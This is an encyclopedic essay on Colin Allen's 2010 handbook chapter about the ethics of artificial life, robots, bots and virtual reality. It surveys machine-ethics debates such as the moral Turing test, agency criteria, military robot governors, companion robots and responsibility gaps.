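# Colin Allen's 2010 chapter on artificial life, artificial agents and virtual reality

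## Colin Allen's work on machine morality before 2010

Colin Allen's *Artificial life, artificial agents, virtual realities* (2010) is a book chapter on the ethical questions raised by artificial life (man-made systems with properties of living things), robots, software agents and virtual reality. Its subtitle, "technologies of autonomous agency", refers to what these technologies have in common, which is that each allows for agents that act without a person directing every step. The chapter is the thirteenth in Luciano Floridi's *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* and starts on page 219, in the part on ethical issues in artificial contexts. It follows Vincent Wiegel's chapter on the ethics of IT artefacts and precedes Stephen Clarke's on new technologies. The publisher's web page for the chapter names only Floridi, as editor, but the table of contents credits Allen.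 The full text is behind a paywall, so this account relies on the publisher's opening summary and a longer abstract.

By 2010 Allen had spent a decade writing, mostly with co-authors, about how to make machines behave acceptably. He came to the subject from philosophy of science and the study of animal minds. He earned his doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1989, and did graduate work in computer science there as a member of the AI Lab. He taught at Texas A&M University until 2004 and was at Indiana University when the handbook appeared. He later moved to Pittsburgh and, in 2023, to the University of California, Santa Barbara. The first article on his publication list, from 1991, is about the problems of attributing concepts to non-human animals. His first monograph, *Species of Mind* (1997, with Marc Bekoff), is about cognitive ethology, the study of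 animal minds through animals' natural behaviour.

### Why machine ethics could not wait

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act on moral considerations. The field had no settled name in the 2000s because it was still new, and Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, gave machine morality, artificial morality and computational morality as alternatives. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, wanted to extend computer ethics, which already dealt with what people do with their computers, to what the machines themselves do. They also wanted to build the capacity for moral decisions into machines. Wendell Wallach worked at Yale's bioethics centre, and Iva Smit was a consultant with a doctorate in psychology.

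They hoped engineers would build what they called an "artificial moral agent", an artificial agent that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. They left open whether it would be a moral agent in the full sense, as an adult human is. An earlier paper by the same three, *Artificial morality* (2005), set the more modest goal of agents that act "as if" they were moral agents. In an interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) compared the word "artificial" in the term to its use in "artificial sweetener", and said that dropping it would risk hiding the designers' part in shaping these systems. The term has stayed contentious. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of working systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) preferred "ethical machine" because both "agent" and "autonomous" were open to dispute.

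Allen began his case for urgency with an example of ordinary software. Before the 2006 article, he drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer registered an attempted purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there, and flagged the account. Allen phoned, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the flag. The incident did little harm, but Allen and his two colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation in the same way. They also called the driverless trains already running at airports and on some metro lines "ethically oblivious".

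Allen and his co-authors argued that careful engineering is not enough, because nobody can foresee what a large system will do. Hundreds of engineers contribute parts, often from different companies, and no single person or group may understand how the assembled system will respond to a new flow of inputs. So designers cannot settle every morally difficult case beforehand. A machine that causes harm it cannot detect may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that is little comfort to the person it harms. Allen and his co-authors concluded that, to keep harm low, the system itself must detect possible harms and choose its actions accordingly.

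The last step does not follow automatically, because someone who accepts that complex systems are unpredictable could equally conclude that companies should build simpler ones or keep a person in charge. The authors allowed for this, writing that if artificial moral agents turned out to have clear limits, attention should shift towards more human intervention. They do not seem to have expected that outcome, since they also wrote that autonomous systems were coming "whether we like it or not".

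None of this required a view about machine consciousness. The three authors disagreed about "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, but agreed that one can work on acceptable behaviour whichever side is right. Allen made the same point using military robots. The US Army and Navy were paying for research into ethical behaviour in robots, including whether autonomous ones could follow the Geneva Conventions, and Allen argued that this question was pressing whether or not the robots had free will. Anderson and Anderson (2007) argued similarly in *Machine Ethics*. The first reason they gave for the field was that what machines were already doing, and would soon do, had ethical ramifications, and they cited a South Korean programme to put a robot in every home by 2010.

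### "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent"

Allen wrote his first paper on the subject with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. It appeared in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2000, and its title plays on Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*. As Allen told it, a leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal. "I am not an ethicist," he said, so he took his ideas to Varner, a colleague who was one.

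The paper opened with the technical question of whether a computer can compute what an ethical theory such as Bentham's or Kant's requires. Under Bentham's utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A program following it would have to list the available actions, predict what each does to everyone it affects, and compare the totals. The prediction has no clear end, because effects have further effects and the theory sets no point at which the program may stop counting them. Under Kant's theory, the test is whether the principle behind an action could hold as a law for everyone. The program would not have to forecast actual effects, but it would have to work out what would follow logically if everyone acted that way. Allen later summarized the problem by saying that there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences, "actual or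 logical", even with perfect information.

This led Allen and colleagues to question whether an ethical theory that no program can implement could be a sufficient guide for people, who compute far more slowly. A utilitarian can reply that the theory defines what makes an action right and was never meant as a procedure for choosing one. On this view, people get by on habits and rules of thumb, and the theory is a standard for judging which habits are good. This reply may rescue the theory, but it does not much help the engineer, who still needs a procedure.

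An engineer also needs a way to tell whether the machine has succeeded, so the 2000 paper adapted the Turing test. In Alan Turing's original version, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to say which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted a test that depended less on conversational skill. In their moral Turing test, the judge receives pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying references removed. If the judge identifies the machine more often than chance, the machine fails.

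The authors saw problems with their own proposal. People often behave badly, so a machine that is indistinguishable from them may still behave worse than anyone would want. A machine that never lied or broke a promise might also fail, because its good behavior could make it easy to tell apart from a person. A second, "comparative" version avoids this by judging whether the machine or the person behaved better morally.

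Aharoni (2024) ran a modified version of the test on the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and rated the model's higher than humans' on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. This result is consistent with a pass by the comparative standard. But the participants judged written evaluations, and the action-based test was meant to keep eloquence from influencing the judgment.

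### The framework of *Moral Machines*

Wallach and Allen (2009) turned these papers into a book for a general audience, *Moral machines*. They described the software of the day as "ethically blind" because it made decisions without explicit moral reasoning. They placed machines on two scales, autonomy (how far a machine operates without direct human oversight) and sensitivity to moral considerations. An aircraft autopilot, for example, has a good deal of autonomy but very little moral sensitivity.

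They distinguished three levels across this space. Under operational morality, the designers and programmers decide nearly everything about what behaviour is acceptable. This suits a machine in a closed setting with few options, because its makers can anticipate the situations it will meet. Functional morality begins when the machine has some capacity of its own to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose among its options accordingly. The third level, full moral agency, is that of human beings. Allen said that the lines between the levels were not sharp, and that he considered it an open question whether machines face any limit at all.

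A program that approves loans can illustrate the three levels. At the operational level, the bank's programmers forbid it to use an applicant's religion, cap repayments as a share of income, and have it send any request above a certain sum to a member of staff. The program applies these limits but cannot notice when a case doesn't fit them. At the functional level, it could detect that a repayment plan would leave a family unable to pay its rent, or that its refusals were concentrated in one neighbourhood, and treat that as a reason to offer different terms. A program with full moral agency would understand what a refusal means to the applicant and could answer for the decision as a loan officer can. Moving from the first level to the second is mostly an engineering problem. Nobody knows how to specify the step to the third, and Wallach and Allen focused on the functional level.

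Tolmeijer and colleagues credit Allen, Smit and Wallach's 2005 paper with the first high-level classification of ways to build functional morality. A top-down design starts from a theory or a set of rules and programs it in. The rules are explicit, so they can be used to explain any decision the machine makes. But rules specific enough to apply without ambiguity in every circumstance are very hard to write, and some require more information than any machine could gather. A bottom-up design relies on learning, or on genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection. Such a system can generalise to new situations from limited information, but once it becomes complex, its designers often cannot tell why it acted as it did. Either design would cause problems for the loan program. A rule against "unfair" refusals is too vague to run, and a program that learns from past lending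 will pick up whatever was unfair in it.

Wallach and Allen favoured a hybrid, which they linked to Aristotle's account of virtue as trained disposition. Training gives the machine quick, fundamentally sound reactions. The machine then reviews the outcomes against explicit principles, often long afterwards, because harm may not be apparent at first. If the outcomes fall short, it retrains its reactions or revises its principles. Allen contrasted this with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, which also corrects itself after a violation but treats the rules of war as fixed. He acknowledged that his own version was far off, saying that a machine able to reform its own principles is perhaps where the project "really does slide down the slope into science fiction".

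### The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*

The reviewer of *Moral Machines* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* called the general framework excellent but raised several objections. The most relevant to the 2010 chapter concerns autonomy. Wallach and Allen treated independence from direct human oversight as crucial to the machines they were considering, and the reviewer thought this biased the whole inquiry towards autonomous solutions. Lifts are in effect robot trains, but they pose no trolley problems because an enclosed shaft keeps people off the track. Surgical robots can work in one of the most ethically constrained settings because a surgeon controls them in real time. The reviewer also distinguished between a machine having enough autonomy to do its job well and having enough to count as an artificial moral agent. For the loan program, the best repair might be to have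 a member of staff read every refusal.

Allen gave a partial answer in the interview. He said that machines already choose among options with moral consequences while nobody watches, so they need to be able to weigh those consequences. This shows that the problem is real, but not that people should have stopped watching the machines, and the reviewer seems to have the stronger argument on that point.

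The reviewer also doubted that human morality was the right model for machines. A special-purpose machine may need only a special-purpose ethics, and a robot cannot plead self-defence as a soldier can, because it is expendable. People already live with lesser moral agents such as dogs, which can follow some rules despite some temptations, while their owners remain responsible for them. Allen's view was closer to the reviewer's than the review suggests. He said that people can get ideas from animals about what is possible for machines that are not full moral agents, and that studying which human signals dogs attend to could help in designing robots.

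The reviewer was more hopeful about top-down design than the book was. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had found that widely shared judgements about trolley cases were consistent with the principle of double effect (roughly, that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means), and had written that principle as a logic program that outputs reasons for its choices. Their program is a counterexample to any claim that top-down ethics cannot run on a computer, but it covers a narrow family of cases and does not address the "Prolegomena" argument about unlimited consequences.

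The reviewer's remaining complaint was that the term "(ro)bots" misleadingly merged physical robots with software agents. Wallach explained in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that he and Allen had coined it to cover both. The reviewer argued that a power grid may fail too fast for anyone to step in, as in the US blackout of 2003, but a company whose bots collect personal data has no such excuse for doing without human oversight. Software also runs in a simpler environment, where designers can log every access to a record and tag the record itself, so a bot that respects privacy should be easier to build than a robot that does. In the handbook chapter, Allen lists robots and bots as separate technologies.

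## Five kinds of technology and the meaning of autonomy

Allen's fifteen-page chapter briefly surveys the technologies, then discusses autonomy in people and in what Allen calls "information-processing artefacts". It goes on to cover the ethical issues one technology at a time and ends with concluding remarks.

### From three headings to five technologies

Allen distinguishes five kinds of technology under three headings. He divides artificial agents into robots, which have bodies, and bots, which exist only as software. He divides virtual reality into anthropomorphic and machine-centred kinds, and treats artificial life as a single kind.

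Banham's *Transcendental Philosophy and Artificial Life* quotes the standard description of artificial life, by the computer scientist Christopher Langton. It covers man-made populations of "semi-autonomous entities" that follow simple local rules and behave in lifelike ways, although no rule governs the population as a whole. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the entities were short programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory. The system introduced random errors and deleted old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. Ray's ancestor program had 80 instructions. Before long, parasites that Ray had not written appeared. These were programs of 45 instructions that could not copy themselves and ran their neighbours' copying code instead.

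Allen counts only systems that are not based on carbon as artificial life. The field is not restricted in this way. *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life* (Stepney, 2025) includes new genes and new amino acids among its possible materials, along with robots and life inside a computer. A bacterium with engineered genes could therefore be artificial life for Stepney but not for Allen.

A robot runs a loop in which sensors measure its surroundings, a program picks a movement, and motors carry it out, changing what the sensors measure next. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that iRobot began selling in 2002, turns when its bumper hits a chair leg and backs away when a downward-facing sensor detects the edge of a stair.

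Bots run a similar loop on data. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, modelled such a program as choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility in the current state *s*:

EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

P is the probability that the action leads to the new state *s′*, U is the value the program assigns to that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Google's advertising auction, which was running well before 2010, roughly fits this model. For each page view, the program multiplies what each advertiser will pay for a click by the chance that the user clicks. An advert that pays $2 a click with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents, and one that pays 50 cents with a 6% chance is worth 3 cents, so the second wins. Burr and his co-authors noted that few real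 programs list every outcome this way. Most rely on rules of thumb that they learn from experience.

The publisher's abstract gives only the names of the two kinds of virtual reality, so any account of how they differ has to be inferred from those names. Anthropomorphic VR is presumably a simulated world that fits human senses and bodies. In the CAVE, for example, which researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago presented in 1992, a person wearing stereo glasses stood in a small room with images projected on its walls. The system tracked the person's head and redrew the scene from each new viewpoint. Machine-centred VR would be a simulated world for a program to act in. Gazebo, a simulator that roboticists at the University of Southern California developed in the early 2000s, sends artificial sensor readings to a robot's control program and moves a simulated robot according to the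 program's commands. The name could also mean a system that gives a person a machine's point of view, as when a surgeon operates through a robot's cameras. The first reading is still a guess, but it seems more likely because the publisher's summary mentions "computational agents and environments".

### Autonomy in people and in artefacts

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law. A person's autonomy is their capacity to govern their own life and choices, including what to aim at. When applied to an artefact, the term means the capacity to operate and change state without direct outside control, and the autonomy scale in *Moral Machines* measured this capacity.

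Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A patient who thinks a treatment over and then follows the doctor's instructions exactly keeps their personal autonomy. Someone with a gambling addiction may have lost much of theirs even when nobody is directing them. A Roomba in an empty house has plenty of machine autonomy but lacks personal autonomy, because iRobot decided that it should clean floors.

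The handbook's chapters on either side of Allen's each address one sense of autonomy. According to the abstracts in Floridi's handbook, Wiegel considers whether IT artefacts need mental states to act morally, and Clarke discusses threats to individual autonomy. Burr and colleagues used both senses in one paper. They called a program that recommends videos autonomous because the program itself decides what to show, even though a designer chose its goal and keeps that goal fixed. They also worried that such programs, by learning from clicks, could steer users away from what benefits them and undermine the users' own autonomy. Making a program more autonomous could therefore make its users less so, and nobody can assess a claim that some technology "increases autonomy" without knowing which kind it refers to.

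An argument goes wrong when "autonomous" changes meaning between premises. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its driverless car is autonomous, that autonomous agents are responsible for what they do, and that the company is therefore not responsible for a crash. The first premise is true in the machine sense, but the second is plausible only for agents that can understand reasons and choose based on them, so the conclusion does not follow. Someone would make a similar mistake by inferring a duty to respect a robot's autonomy from the duty to respect a patient's.

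Computer ethicists have debated a version of the manufacturer's argument. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become "so autonomous that the original designer is no longer responsible". A self-modifying program may well be harder to predict, which could affect how much blame its designer deserves. But that argument depends on what the designer could foresee and control, and calling the program autonomous doesn't strengthen it.

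Research on artificial life adds another sense of autonomy. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, found no agreement in the field on what the word meant, and they distinguished behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does on its own, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. Hayles quotes a definition closer to the constitutive sense from the biologist Francisco Varela and a co-author, who saw autonomy in the capacity of living things "to assert their existence" and to make a world significant for themselves. A bacterium has constitutive autonomy but no personal autonomy, and a Roomba has neither. Froese and colleagues observed that researchers who focus on behaviour tend to play down the difference between machines and organisms, while those who focus on constitution tend to treat it as absolute. The summary of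 Allen's chapter mentions only people and artefacts, so he may not have discussed this sense.

### Floridi and Sanders's criteria for an agent

Floridi's own chapter in the handbook, on information ethics, takes up what counts as a moral agent. He had already proposed criteria for agency with the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, counted a system as an agent if it has three properties:

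- It is interactive, meaning that it can respond to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose a rule *f* gives a system's next state, *f*(*s*, *i*), from its current state *s* and an input *i*. The system is interactive if some inputs affect its next state, autonomous if it can change state without input, and adaptable if it can replace *f* itself.

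Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction at which someone describes it. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, defined a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated range of values and a stated feature that it represents. A wine taster's level might include bouquet and acidity, and a buyer's might include price and vintage. A stone watched with the naked eye for ten seconds from ten metres away is not interactive, but over a long enough period it erodes, and so changes state in response to its surroundings.

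A thermostat can be described with three observables: the room temperature, the dial setting and whether the heating is on. At this level, the thermostat is interactive, because the heating comes on when the room cools. It is not autonomous, because every change follows a change in the temperature or the dial. It is not adaptable either, because the rule "on below the setting, off above it" never changes. So it is not an agent at this level. If an observer leaves out the temperature, the heating seems to go on and off by itself and the thermostat looks autonomous. If the observer leaves out the dial, the switching point seems to shift without explanation, and the observer might call the thermostat adaptable too.

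A spam filter that learns is a harder case. A simple one counts how often each word occurs in junk mail and in wanted mail. Suppose that "invoice" occurs in 5% of a user's junk mail and 0.5% of their wanted mail, and that the two kinds arrive in equal numbers. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a message containing the word is junk is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 91%. The user then takes a job in accounting and moves so many invoices out of the junk folder that the word comes to occur in 5% of wanted mail too. The probability falls to 50%, and the filter starts letting invoices through.

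To a user who sees only the mailbox, this filter is interactive and adaptable. It is also autonomous if it does things between messages, such as emptying the junk folder every month. A filter that acts only when a message arrives or the user corrects it would not be autonomous, however well it learned. At the programmer's level, the filter is not adaptable, because the word counts are part of its state and the procedure that updates them never changes. Floridi and Sanders likewise said that learning software in general appears to be an agent to a customer who cannot see the code, but not to someone who reads it.

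The criteria are best read as making explicit that calling anything an agent, including a person, involves leaving some of its workings out of the description. A program could therefore stop being an agent because somebody published its source code. This may seem odd, but a neuroscientist with a complete description of a brain might also find fixed rules governing how its connections change, and few people would conclude that the brain's owner was not an agent.

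*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* gives a less accommodating answer, with special weight on the designer's level. It describes a program as controlled by a table that the program can modify completely, partly or not at all. It argues that a program that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for it, whatever the user sees. This is a reasonable rule for assigning blame, since designers are the ones who can read the table. But it does not clearly refute Floridi and Sanders, who had separated morality from responsibility. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is morally good if all its actions stay within a chosen threshold and evil if any action violates it, even if the agent lacks free will and mental states. By this definition, the spam filter could be an evil agent and its designer could still be to blame.

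Floridi and Sanders cited the "Prolegomena" by Allen, Varner and Zinser. The summary and abstract of Allen's chapter don't show whether he used Floridi and Sanders's criteria.

### What the list holds together

The summary of Allen's chapter suggests that the five technologies are loosely connected because robots, bots and artificial life are agents or contain them, and virtual realities are places where agents can act. A simulated kitchen counts because a person or a program can act in it. Computer games and flight simulators would count too, and perhaps much ordinary software. Machine autonomy is not common to all five, since the CAVE redraws its scene only when someone moves.

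The five kinds also overlap. A program that plays a shopkeeper in a virtual world is a bot, and the world it operates in is VR. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele discusses research that uses software agents as "virtual humans" inside simulations, and doubts that they resemble people closely enough for the purpose. In *Why Is Virtual Reality Interesting for Philosophers?*, Metzinger (2018) proposed research on merging human-controlled avatars with virtual agents. It would be hard to tell whether a gesture by such a merged figure came from a person or a bot.

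Robots can overlap with artificial life in the same way. In 1994 Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved the controller of a small wheeled robot by testing many variants, keeping those that moved fast without hitting walls, and recombining them. The result was an embodied artificial agent produced by a method from artificial life. Such overlaps are to be expected because the categories answer separate questions, such as whether an agent has a physical body, whom a simulated environment suits, and whether a system has the properties of living things. The list works well enough as a checklist for ethical problems, but a single system may need checking under several headings.

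### Where a present-day AI agent would fall

An AI agent built on a language model is a bot on Allen's list. The model receives a goal, chooses an action such as running a search or editing a file, receives the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. The agent would be part of an embodied agent if it were connected to a robot's motors. If its developers test it in a simulated office, it may also be acting in machine-centred VR.

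A system built on a language model is clearly interactive by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. A bare language model is not autonomous, because it does nothing until someone sends it text, but a program that keeps calling the model can make the whole system autonomous. Adaptability again depends on the level of abstraction. The numbers set in training usually stay the same while the model works, but an agent that keeps notes on its mistakes will treat the next task differently, and a user who sees only its behaviour would say that its rules had changed.

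Some recent work requires more than this. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, pointed out that AI textbooks call their systems agents without argument, and separated the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of which parts of its behaviour are actions. Wong described two approaches to the first question. The architectural approach looks for the internal organisation that agency requires, such as a capacity for reasons or central control of the body. It risks ruling out designs merely because they are unfamiliar. The behavioural approach considers whether observers need to attribute beliefs and desires to a system to make sense of what it does. They don't need to for a thermostat, because its purpose explains its behaviour well enough. This approach risks attributing agency too widely, because people readily see agency even in moving geometric shapes.

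Wong thought that both kinds of evidence were necessary, and looked for both in ChatGPT. In one set of conversational tests, judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and real humans were human 67% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to produce outputs that earn reward, gave some architectural reason to say that ChatGPT had goals. Against this, Wong cited weak results on abstract reasoning puzzles and the lack of a good explanation of how training produced the model's abilities. The first objection is weaker now because models have become much better at reasoning, but the second still has some force. Wong was also assessing a chatbot, and the behavioural case is stronger for a system that pursues a task over many steps and recovers when one fails.

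In *Generative models of living development*, Yin and Wu (2026) accepted "artificial agent" as a useful engineering term for systems that sense, learn and act, but held that it leaves open whether they are genuine agents. Their main distinction is between succeeding at a task by someone else's standard and having standards of better and worse that come from the system's own organisation. An animal has standards of its own because some conditions keep it alive and others damage it. A machine does not gain such standards just because one of its variables is labelled "energy" or "pain". For Yin and Wu, the variable would have to help keep the system working, shape its behaviour in several areas, leave it vulnerable when disturbed, and change with its history. Even then, they would conclude only that the system functions as if something mattered to it, and leave open whether it experiences anything.

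In a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger, the battery level meets part of this test, since the robot stops if the battery runs out. But the battery level affects little besides the trip to the charger, and its role does not change as the robot gains experience. A typical language-model agent is far more capable but may do worse on this test, because it can keep running whether or not it books the right flight. Tierra's programs arguably came closer than either, since they vanished if they failed to reproduce.

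An agent's own standards may not have to come from self-maintenance. Even Yin and Wu accept that a person may go hungry to keep a promise, and they trace such standards to social life. A defender of artificial agency could say that training plays a comparable part for a language model, and Wong's remark about reinforcement learning lends this some support. The question is then whether a goal that developers instilled can become the system's own. Philosophers of personal autonomy have not settled a similar question about the goals people acquire from their upbringing.

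## The ethical questions the chapter raises

Before he turns to autonomous agents, Allen relates the chapter's technologies to philosophers' general worries about technology. The first is unintended harm. People may gradually lose freedom and dignity by depending too heavily on machines, or a technology may fail and cause a catastrophe. He adds that the risks and rewards of a new technology are hard to assess. People with privileged access or technical knowledge may also gain political and economic power over everyone else, which he calls a de facto technocracy.

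These worries also apply to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The loss of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, an example not in Allen's summary, involved both dependence on technology and catastrophe. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The usual reference on the difficulty of assessing risk is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which argues that a society can easily change a technology while it is new but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are obvious, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily.

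According to the abstract in Floridi's handbook, Allen asks three questions about artificial life, robots and bots: what agency these systems have, whether people can make them respect ethical boundaries, and how they may reduce human freedom or autonomy. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a video recommender could follow all its makers' rules and still make its users less autonomous.

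Other writers had taken positions on most of the issues for each technology by 2010, and Allen gave some of his own views elsewhere.

### Robots that carry weapons

In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, published a 117-page design for a military robot that would obey the laws of war. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier 2008) reprinted the conclusions. Arkin wanted robots that obey international law and "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity". He did not think that soldiers set a very high standard, and cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. As Allen summarized the reasoning, people commit war crimes when they are angry or scared, and robots would not have those reactions.

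The central component is an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the robot's ordinary controls and its weapons. In the version that Arkin's group later ran in simulation, the robot may fire only if

*I* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ *O*₂ ∨ …)

Here *I* means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty for the mission. Each *F* is a prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and each *O* is an order that requires force. So any single prohibition stops an attack, and the robot does nothing without such an order.

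Suppose a robot with orders to destroy enemy vehicles identifies one beside a museum. The governor blocks the shot because attacks near cultural property are prohibited, and it reports the rule to the operator. If the vehicle drives out to an open road, the prohibition lapses. The program then looks for the weapon and firing position that would stop the vehicle with the least harm to its surroundings. If every option would do too much damage for the target's military value, the robot does not fire.

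The logic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in *I* and in the facts that trigger each *F*. The governor protects a museum only if the robot has identified the building as a museum. Arkin's group acknowledged assuming that robots would be able to tell targets apart in the confusion of battle. Arkin's conclusions listed "daunting problems", including how to turn international law into a form that a machine can reason with in real time. Nicholas Weaver, a reader of Schneier's post, remarked that "rules of engagement" could replace "ethics" throughout. That seems a fair description, but a robot that reliably followed good rules of engagement would still be a considerable achievement.

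Allen thought Arkin could treat the rules as fixed only because he had restricted himself to well-defined battlefields and identifiable enemies. He also worried that people would be tempted to use robots in other settings. A soldier at the front, for example, might like the idea of sending one into a cave with permission to kill anything that moves. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) thanked Allen for his counsel in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research.

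The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), agreed that restricting such weapons to narrow domains could make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. He objected to the comparison with human soldiers because he thought it relied on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view of ethics. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in a thousand engagements and robots would kill six. A consequentialist counts four lives saved. Someone who holds that each civilian has a right not to be attacked will answer that six violations remain, and that an army cannot excuse them by pointing to a worse alternative. Arkin's best reply is that a commander who has to send somebody also needs a justification for sending the force that will kill more civilians. That argument would be hard to answer if the figures were known.

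 Nobody had such figures in 2007.

Sparrow had also argued, in 2007, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, because the programmer could not have predicted it, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, responded with a "responsibility advisor", a program that operators go through before a mission. The robot may not use lethal force until someone has accepted responsibility for it. This establishes who has agreed to take the blame, but leaves open whether that person deserves it when the robot does something that no briefing could have covered.

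### Robots as companions

Allen's third question, about human freedom and autonomy, also applies to gentler machines. From the late 1990s Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, studied children and old people with what she called "relational artifacts", machines that behave as if they have feelings and needs. She mostly observed people and interviewed them at length. In 2001 she and her colleagues introduced sixty children, aged five to thirteen, to two laboratory robots: Kismet, a head with an expressive face, and Cog, a humanoid torso. Even after one of Cog's builders showed children how it worked and let them control its movements, they went back to treating it as a playmate.

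Turkle's group also lent robotic toys to families and took a robotic doll and Paro, a furry robotic seal, into nursing homes. One resident, a 72-year-old whom Turkle called Ruth, was depressed because her son had broken off contact. She decided that Paro was depressed too, stroked it and told it that she knew life was hard. Turkle thought that Ruth was comforting herself. Turkle worried about what people would expect from a relationship if they grew used to companions that could not understand them, and that families might feel free to visit less.

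Interviews of this kind show how attached people can become to robots, but they cannot show that the robots displaced human company. In a related experiment, Turkle and two colleagues brought Paro, a robot seal, to nursing-home residents, switched either on or off. They found more social interaction around the working robot, especially when staff joined in. This suggests that Paro can give people something to talk about, at least when someone else is in the room, but nursing homes should worry about residents who have Paro and no visitors.

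In his interview, Allen accepted part of the worry. If Kismet looks sad in response to a sad face, the person may assume it has more empathy than it does, which is dangerous if the machine cannot help with whatever caused the sadness. But he thought a morally sensitive robot would have to detect anger or sadness in the people around it, because these are reasons to reconsider what it is doing. He was less worried than Turkle about children. He did not think robotic pets were inherently bad for them, and expected such pets to bring children together in play.

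Turkle's experience with Cog suggests that telling people the robot feels nothing would do little as a safeguard, since the children hardly changed their behaviour after seeing the mechanism.

### Bots and harm that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a bot does harm that no one involved expected, sometimes nobody is responsible. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. A program that keeps learning after its release changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict or correct in time. According to Matthias, society must either stop using such machines or accept that its usual way of assigning responsibility no longer covers them.

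The best reply is that a company can be responsible for taking a risk even if it did not foresee the particular harm. Anyone who releases a learning program knows that it will learn things nobody planned, just as a dog's owner knows that dogs sometimes bite. The law can also make the company pay without finding it at fault, on the ground that whoever profits from the program should pay for the harm it causes.

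A small Canadian case from 2024 concerned a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which was contrary to the airline's policy. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this denial to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected the idea, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

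Blame is harder to assign when several bots cause harm together. On 6 May 2010, three weeks after the handbook's publication, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the crash to a fund's automated program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. A firm could truthfully have said that its program had worked as designed. Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, which shows that someone can take responsibility for preventing future harm even when blame for past harm is unclear.

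Some critics told Allen that calling machines "agents" encourages people to deny responsibility for the consequences of their technology. He took this seriously, but thought the phrase "artificial moral agent" might sound odd enough to make users wary of overestimating the machines. Judging by the airline's argument, the critics seem to have predicted companies' behavior more accurately.

### What people owe to artificial life

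With artificial life, the system itself might be harmed. Thiel, Bergmann and Grey, in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*, asked how researchers should treat any digital creatures they create. They started from Bentham's view that the capacity to suffer is what matters morally, and noted that a creature can suffer without being able to reason or speak. If a digital creature could suffer, even without a body, its maker might have duties to it, including taking care over the world it would live in.

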